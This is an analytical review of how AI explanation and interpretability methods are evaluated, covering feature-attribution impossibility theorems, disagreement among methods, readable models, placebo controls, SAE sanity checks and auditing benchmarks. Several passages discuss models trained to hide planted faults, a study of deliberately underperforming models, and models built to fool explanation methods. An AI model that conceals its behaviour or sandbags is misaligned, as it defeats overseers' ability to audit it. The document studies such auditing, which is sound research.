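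A judge who knows the answer therefore overrates a tool, much as saliency maps on X-rays looked more useful when the tester already suspected the hospital tag. The gap also makes a poor result hard to interpret. Plain text completion and the version with generated prompts give the same kind of access to the target, but their success rates differ by 23 points. AuditBench measures a method as packaged for one agent. The low score for SAEs could come from the features, the way the researchers filtered them, or the agent's inability to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect packaging to matter less as agents become more capable.

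### Drifting proxies

Critics of proxy tasks point to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. A lie detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark by catching only the models that write down that they are about to lie, and miss a model that deceives more carefully. On AuditBench, a developer could raise a tool's score by making it better at drawing out training documents that a naturally occurring fault wouldn't have.

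Nanda's team replies that researchers shouldn't treat a proxy task as a benchmark to maximise. They should keep looking for ways it could diverge from the real goal, and replace it when it does. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how they would notice a divergence when the real goal concerns future models, which nobody can test yet. Varying how behaviours are planted in the test models, as AuditBench does, is a partial check. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by uplift, says it is unclear whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

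Giving up practical tasks wouldn't stop researchers from optimising a proxy. Those who spent 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs were also optimising one, and it was further from any practical use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying a study of SAE-based probes, warns that this error may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Results on a practical task can at least show researchers that a method isn't helping.

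### Uplift without understanding

A method can also help an investigator without teaching anyone how the model works. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog essay, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric. It warns that if metrics decide which research continues, the scoreboard for understanding will drop out of use. In that case, researchers who work with model internals will do extra work, lose to black-box methods that don't require it, and have no time left for the science. The essay favors committing to one aim or the other.

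It gives activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders as examples. The autoencoders' own developers warn that the descriptions can include things that aren't in the activation. Such a tool might raise an investigator's success rate and still give a false account of the model.

One reply is that a proxy task can require understanding. In the auditing game, a team wins by identifying the model's goal, not by improving its behavior. Researchers can also test their account of a model by using it to predict the effect of a change, then making the change. When the answer is known, false accounts tend to count against a tool. For example, honesty steering produced confessions to nonexistent faults, and the agent's success rate fell by 13 points. An investigator of a real model doesn't know the answer, so she needs a separate way to confirm each lead.

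This argument supports the task more than the tools. A correct answer shows that the investigator understood the fault, but she may have learned nothing from the model's internals. Steering, for instance, can succeed by getting the model to reveal the fault in its output. The Pando benchmark is designed to distinguish this from insight into the internals.

Some researchers would keep developing tools that perform worse than questioning today, because questioning may stop working on models that are better at hiding things. A 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, offers some support, since black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. But AuditBench gives little sign so far that tools for reading internals will succeed where questioning fails. On its hardest targets, which were trained on conversations with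 stronger concealment, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat.

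## Fourth view: explanations added after the fact cannot be relied on in general

AuditBench used planted faults, so its researchers could tell when an investigator was right. A loan applicant can't check a lender's explanation that way. People who hold the fourth view conclude that she shouldn't rely on it, even if the method has done well elsewhere.

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives the simplest argument for this view. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a complicated model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user doesn't know where. This argument is a bit too strong, and easier to rebut than the mathematical ones, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that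 an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and that can be true however complicated the model is.

### What an attribution can hide

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution score can work out how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

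With only one feature, completeness alone requires the score to be f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose a lender's model uses only savings, the applicant has £5,000, and the baseline is two people, one with no savings and one with £10,000. The lender could be using any of these four models, each of which is linear between the values shown.

| Model | Output at £0 | £4,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £10,000 | SHAP value of savings | Effect of £1,000 more |
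|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 | +2 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 | −2 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 | +10 |
| D | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 0 |

Models A and B give the applicant the same output and the same SHAP value for savings, but saving more helps her under A and hurts her under B. Under C, savings get a value of zero, although another £1,000 matters most in this model. Under D, savings get the largest value, although small changes in them make no difference. All four SHAP values are correct, but they compare the applicant with people at £0 and £10,000, and she wants to know what would happen at £6,000. Because of linearity, the same mismatch can occur for one feature in a model with many.

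The theorem is more general. Take any two ways in which the output might respond near the applicant's value, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model, in the worst case over all the rising models it might face, and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

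Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 0 + 1, so no rule is better than guessing.

This holds under two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range she is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as A to D do. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP does reveal their response.

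Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence that SHAP does not work on most of the models people train, which the theorem cannot show because it is about the worst case. They proved that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the experiment tested single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

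Researchers sometimes draw the conclusion that fails for model C. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked the more basic question of whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model's other predictions.

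They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible, for example all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction for her own case, she can discard every model that would have predicted something else. The explanation lets her also discard the models that would have received a different explanation. She then picks other cases at random and lists every combination of predictions that the models left after the first step could make for them. The explanation is informative if, for some number of cases, there is some chance that it shortens this list.

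This is a weak requirement, since it would be enough to learn how the model behaves in a tiny region around the applicant. Common methods still fail to meet it when the set of possible models is large.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | The slope itself can't change too quickly |
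| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The tree's depth is below some limit |
| Anchor: a rule under which most cases get the same label | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree's depth is below some limit |
| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous functions, if a search found it without proving it is the nearest | It is the nearest one, or the tree's depth is below some limit |

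The gradient is the easiest case to picture. Wiggles added to a linear model can be so small that they barely change any prediction, yet have any slope at a given point. The gradient at that point is then no guide to the model's overall trend. But if the recipient knows the model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole model.

SHAP fails even for additive models built from deep trees, although it reports each feature's contribution to the prediction exactly, because the contribution could be completely different for someone with slightly more savings. Günther and colleagues proved that the failures in the table persist even with explanations for any finite number of people (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), because a flexible enough model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour in a very small area.

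These results assume that the recipient rules out models only when she is certain. An analyst might reasonably treat very jagged models as unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. But an explanation that counts as informative may still rule out very little. The proof for trees with at most K levels of splits uses more than 2ᴷ cases, which is over a million when K is 20. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and they still find explanations useful for debugging and exploring data. For high-stakes uses, they suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a lender could guarantee that its decision stays the same within a stated range of incomes.

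### Different reasons for the same prediction

Users who know none of this mathematics can still run into trouble when they try a second tool. At the online retailer, three tools gave partly different reasons for the same fraud scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found similar conflicts among six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photos.

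They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers used the interviews to define several measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. The lists "income, debt, age" and "debt, income, age" have a feature agreement of 1 but a rank agreement of 1/3.

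For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photos, agreement depended on whether the features were regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP had 95% of their top regions in common, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. On the tabular data, methods disagreed about a neural network at least as much as about logistic regression, which fits the idea that simple models are easier to explain.

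As with the fraud lists, two conflicting explanations may both be true. In the savings example, a gradient would describe the effect of another £1,000, while SHAP compares the applicant with the baseline. But users often don't know which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then see fewer conflicts, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

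Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model that bases its decisions on a forbidden feature while popular explanation methods produce harmless-looking reasons for those decisions.

### Models that people can read

If explanations of complicated models are unreliable, one solution is to avoid complicated models. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs and a secret formula. An algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence model for the same task. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates.

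CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The finished list is both the model and its explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model. Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

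COMPAS is an easy model to match, though. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. Matching it is good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula, but weak evidence that readable models can compete with the best machine learning.

Comparisons on tabular data give better evidence. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranked six types of model by AUROC on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which mainly add up a separate curve for each feature, had the best average rank, at 2.75. LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, had 2.80 and 3.20. But the paper's own two models, which are more compact, were 0.6 to 1.4 points behind these three on average. People may therefore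 have to give up some accuracy to get a model they can understand at a glance.

The loss in performance can be much larger on a particular dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of seven datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another, it scored 0.36 and XGBoost scored 0.97, although a decision tree reached 0.93. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on many features acting together. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets and found that compact models also take significantly longer to train.

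Rudin accepts that readable models need more computation and expertise, and that companies will struggle to charge for a formula anyone can copy. She suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That seems easy to justify, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much from one dataset to the next.

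Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but write that nobody yet knows how to build a language model that way. Explanations added afterwards are therefore often the only option.

### Whether people understand readable models

A model that people can read may still not help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight, and only some of them could see its coefficients. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same price, with one exception.

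As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels. They suspected that the numbers were distracting people from the odd layout, so in the last experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments. Among those who saw it, the difference essentially disappeared.

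The participants were lay people using a new tool, and an analyst who worked with the model every day might learn when to doubt it. The experiments also didn't test auditing, which is a large part of the case for readable models. A regulator reading the coefficients would probably question $350,000 for a bathroom. Still, an organisation that gives staff a readable model needs to test whether the model improves their decisions, as it would with any other explanation.

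### Testing the system instead

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They would prefer thorough testing of the whole system's performance, which could include clinical trials. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, the reasoning behind this position is that clinicians would rather make effective use of information from a source they trust than fully understand how the source produced it.

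This approach avoids the impossibility results because it involves no claims about why the model behaves as it does. But testing covers only the conditions the testers include. Rudin mentions a network that learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and then fail when the hospital bought new equipment.

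Explanations might help to find such faults. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and Accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems. *Why We Do Need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends a larger role for them in medicine. However, in the X-ray experiments by Adebayo's group, saliency maps were poor at exposing a false cue that nobody suspected. Testing the system at a second hospital with different machines may find such cues more reliably.

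In some settings, performance tests can't replace explanations. US law, for example, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and a lender can't meet that requirement by reporting its model's average accuracy.

### Foundations before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues share many of the sceptics' complaints but think better foundations could make explanations reliable. Of the conference papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. The practitioners they surveyed had mostly chosen a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

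They want researchers to start by stating who needs the explanation and for what, which properties it must have, and what result would prove the claim wrong. They aren't asking researchers to pause work on methods, and their idea of foundations includes clear goals and evaluations as well as theorems. They exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding.

One objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it, so explanation methods might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models' accuracy improve, while explanation research has no comparable sign of progress. That contrast holds for the field as a whole, but less so for narrow tasks such as finding planted faults, where researchers can count successes.

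Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI Is Causality in Disguise*, argues that the missing foundation is a causal model, an account of which variables affect which others, and how. Karimi proves that someone with the true causal model could correctly answer six standard kinds of question about the data, the AI model and its decisions. Getting a causal model that people can use is difficult. Researchers can trace every calculation inside a neural network, but there are far too many for anyone to follow, so researchers would still have to group the calculations into something understandable.

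### One model and one question

The impossibility results are about large sets of models, but a lender has one model and can run it as often as it likes. In the savings example, the lender can answer the applicant's question by running the model once with savings set to £6,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach themselves. To test whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature, a tester can try many random values and see whether the output changes. If the tester knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of effects of a chosen size, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits questions about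 a few features.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals should be similarly testable. It gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form and suspects that the model assumes doctors are men. But if every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron might respond to men in general. The researcher could check by trying sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs.

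If a claim passes tests like these, people have good reason to rely on it for that model and that question, even if the method that suggested it would fail on many other models. A sceptic can fairly reply that the evidence now comes mostly from the tests. If a lender has to run its model at £6,000 to confirm an explanation, it could skip the explanation and tell the applicant the result. An explanation is more useful when nobody knows which of a fraud model's 111 features to test, provided it picks them better than chance.

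## Could the same score be earned without a real explanation?

An explanation method can score well on a test for reasons unrelated to the content of its explanations. Users may be more attentive simply because a system gives reasons, and an automated score may reflect how researchers built the test. To rule this out, a test needs a control that keeps everything except the explanation's content. If the control scores as high as the real explanation, the score isn't due to that content. The 2018 scrambling test used such a control for saliency maps, and researchers have since built similar ones for user studies and for tools that read language models.

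### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but tells the user nothing new. Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in 2019 in a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* reports that the placebos raised users' trust and sense of understanding about as much as real explanations did, but the study was small.

The newer paper reports its own experiment with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, each solved with one of two tactics, a fork or a pin. After a wrong move, the system showed them the best move. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which was already obvious from the recommendation. The third got a real reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.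 The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who took two moves and 32 seconds scored 0.125.

| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people with placebos did significantly better than people with no explanation. If the study had ended there and had no placebo group, the researchers might have attributed the rise from 0.119 with no explanation to 0.126 with real ones to the content of the real explanations, although placebos produced a larger rise. In the test, people with real explanations did significantly better than people with placebos, but not significantly better than people with no explanation. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, took more than five minutes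 or made more than ten mistakes. That filter depends on how well people did, so it could have distorted the comparison.

The data don't support the abstract's claim that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied, because satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 respondents per group, the survey could also have missed a moderate effect. But respondents rated the real reasons no higher than the empty ones, even when asked directly how much the explanations explained.

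Researchers can also use random explanations as a control. Amarasinghe and colleagues included both random and irrelevant explanations in their fraud study. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlights produced most of the gain that the real heatmaps did. But a random explanation may do harm. Nourani and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations that clash with users' expectations can make them think a model is less accurate. A real explanation could then beat a random one without helping, so a study also needs a group that sees no explanation.

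### Features of random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get a language model to label them. The language model reads snippets of text in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness". A second language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text. In a version called detection, it picks out the snippets that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some words marked and judges whether those words fit the description. In simulation, it predicts the activation on every word. A high score shows that the description fits the feature. Researchers have often also taken a high score as a sign that the target model learned the feature.

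*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such mistakes to a famous one in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to emotions. The paper recommends running interpretability tools on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, to see whether the tools still return an explanation.

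Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE. They also ran a control that left the weights unchanged but replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained network, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The scores could therefore show that features tracked the text, but not whether the network had learned anything from it.

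In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people accepted the result but blamed the scoring. One reply points out that a feature active on a single word is the easiest to describe. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find plenty of these features. The thread also quotes Anthropic's researchers, who had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-word features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

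The data from Heap and colleagues fit this account. Sample features from their random networks respond to words such as "trainers", "papers" and "small". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words at every layer, while in the trained network the spread grew in later layers, and some features covered many words and still matched their descriptions. The description "the word 'papers'" may be accurate for a random network's feature, but it isn't evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show SAEs finding more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

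Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the activation. They froze one of the two at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

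| SAE | Share of variation rebuilt | Classifying text with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second measure is how accurately the single best feature identifies a property such as a text's sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The third tests whether changing features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that people there speak French. On descriptions, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the SAE with the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88.

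Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline figures use the best random version for each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for rebuilding activations, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. The nearly frozen decoder also isn't very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is what matters for descriptions, because they are about when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

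The experiment does show that the baseline is high. Random directions give an accuracy of 0.69, so 0.72 with one feature is much less impressive than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE with 73,728 features will always have some that happen to line up with a concept. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding most of the true features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, four types of SAE all reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

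Gaps of a few points are hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing one arbitrary choice at a time. On a small Pythia model, drawing different example snippets from the same collection accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For three of the four scores they tested, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was the exception, but its scores were unreliable in other ways, and even rewording the description changed them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the most widely used set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

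In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose do without written descriptions, which removes the noise of writing them. But single-word features would presumably still score well, so researchers would need to compare the results with those from a random network.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

The way a program builds the test items can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. In a typical run for a GPT-2 feature, the scorer is given 20 snippets that activate the feature and 5 that don't, all with some words marked. It should answer yes for each snippet whose marked words fit the description.

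In the activating snippets, the program marks every word whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's peak. The non-activating snippets have no such words, so it marks some at random. The number it marks in each is the average number of active words in the activating snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active words below the 30% cutoff, so the non-activating snippets get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

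Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the description nor the text. It classifies a snippet as activating unless the snippet has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to non-activating ones. For one feature, every activating snippet had one mark and every non-activating snippet had two, so the rule classified all 25 correctly. Over 1,001 runs on 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating snippets accepted and the share of non-activating snippets rejected, so a scorer that accepts every snippet gets 0.5.

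The comparison favours the rule, because the rule must be given the number of marks on the non-activating snippets. Another version infers that number from the run, answering yes to any snippet with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on 27 runs for a Gemma model. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, but running the scoring program reproduced them exactly, along with the stored order of the snippets.

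A shortcut can exist in the data without the language models using it. To check whether they did, Chen gave the non-activating snippets the same pattern of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of a Llama model that had done some of the original scoring changed by only 0.001. A published gap between two SAEs also stayed about the same. So Chen doesn't show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. But the evidence that the shortcut doesn't affect rankings is also limited. A separate test of whether a similar cue reorders features covered only 49 of them, and it flagged none of the 200 trials in which Chen had planted such a cue.

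Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the explanation. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats that rule with the real explanation and fails to beat it with one from another feature. Scorers can meet the second condition. On new snippets without the position cue, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. Shuffling the descriptions takes little work, so there seems to be no good reason to leave this control out.

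### Asking the model

A tool that reads a language model's internals to explain its behaviour may seem to work when the model would have given the same information if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. The obvious control is to ask the model. AuditBench trained all its target models to hide their behaviour, but *Pando* varies whether its models explain themselves truthfully.

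The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each case has ten named fields, and each copy follows its own hidden decision tree, which uses one to four of those fields. A third of the copies also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". Another third learned to cite fields that don't affect the decision, and the rest learned no explanations.

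An agent then gets ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 turns this information into a rule, GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share of the model's decisions that the rule predicts correctly. To ask the model for its reasons, the researchers start its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let I be the average amount of information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the case itself already give. Then for an ideal agent

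gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

To see why, suppose the probability of a yes is p without the tool and q with it. The best guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p) without the tool and max(q, 1 − q) with it, so it improves by at most |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| is at most √(K/2), where K measures how far the tool moved the prediction. The average of K is I, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average improvement is at most √(I/2).

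I is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin flip is worth about 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.01 nats, an ideal agent's accuracy can rise by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. If the model's own explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't help an ideal agent. A real agent might gain more, because the tool could draw its attention to a pattern in the examples that it had missed.

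| Added to the ten examples | No explanations learned | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

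Relevance patching, the best of the tools, is related to the plain gradient and scores how much each field contributed to the decision. When the models were truthful, asking them for their reasons raised accuracy by 8.8 points and did at least as well as any tool. When they gave false reasons, asking was slightly worse than having only the examples. An investigator of a real model doesn't know which of the three kinds she has, but relevance patching worked about equally well on all of them. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps the network's paths to an answer, gave no reliable gain on any kind.

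Another of Pando's baselines, a simple program with no access to the internals, generates many decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It scored 77.1% on the models with no explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where relevance patching scored 78.7%. The program has an advantage because the rule's true form, a decision tree, is built into it, but its results suggest that an agent could get much of relevance patching's gain by using the examples better. Relevance patching has a clearer lead at identifying which fields matter. On the models with no explanations, its F1 score was 78%, against 68% for the program and 62% for the agent with only examples.

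Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools failed because they show what the model represents, not what it uses. A model has to register a car's colour to read the description, whether or not colour affects its decision. To test this, they measured what accounted for the differences in the scores each tool gave to five fields in the car task. With relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation, and which field it was explained only 3%. With the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. Their explanation fits the results well for most tools, but not for one SAE method that weights features by their gradients, because its scores depended on neither factor.

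The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from a public collection made for the original Gemma models, so they might lack features for a rule that the researchers trained in later. Poor presentation of their output may also have held them back, as it did several tools on AuditBench. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for better ways to combine and present the tools' output. It tried 78 versions, some of them with SAE features, and the best beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

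## Do more accurate explanations help people more?

People who hold the first view care about accuracy partly because they expect accurate explanations to be more useful, while people who hold the second want to see that in users' performance. If accuracy scores don't predict performance, a developer who picks the method with the best score may not get the one that helps users most.

### Early comparisons of saliency maps

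*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes a study in which 320 lay people judged whether an image classifier had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heat map. The researchers scored the maps on three common measures of quality. Among photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

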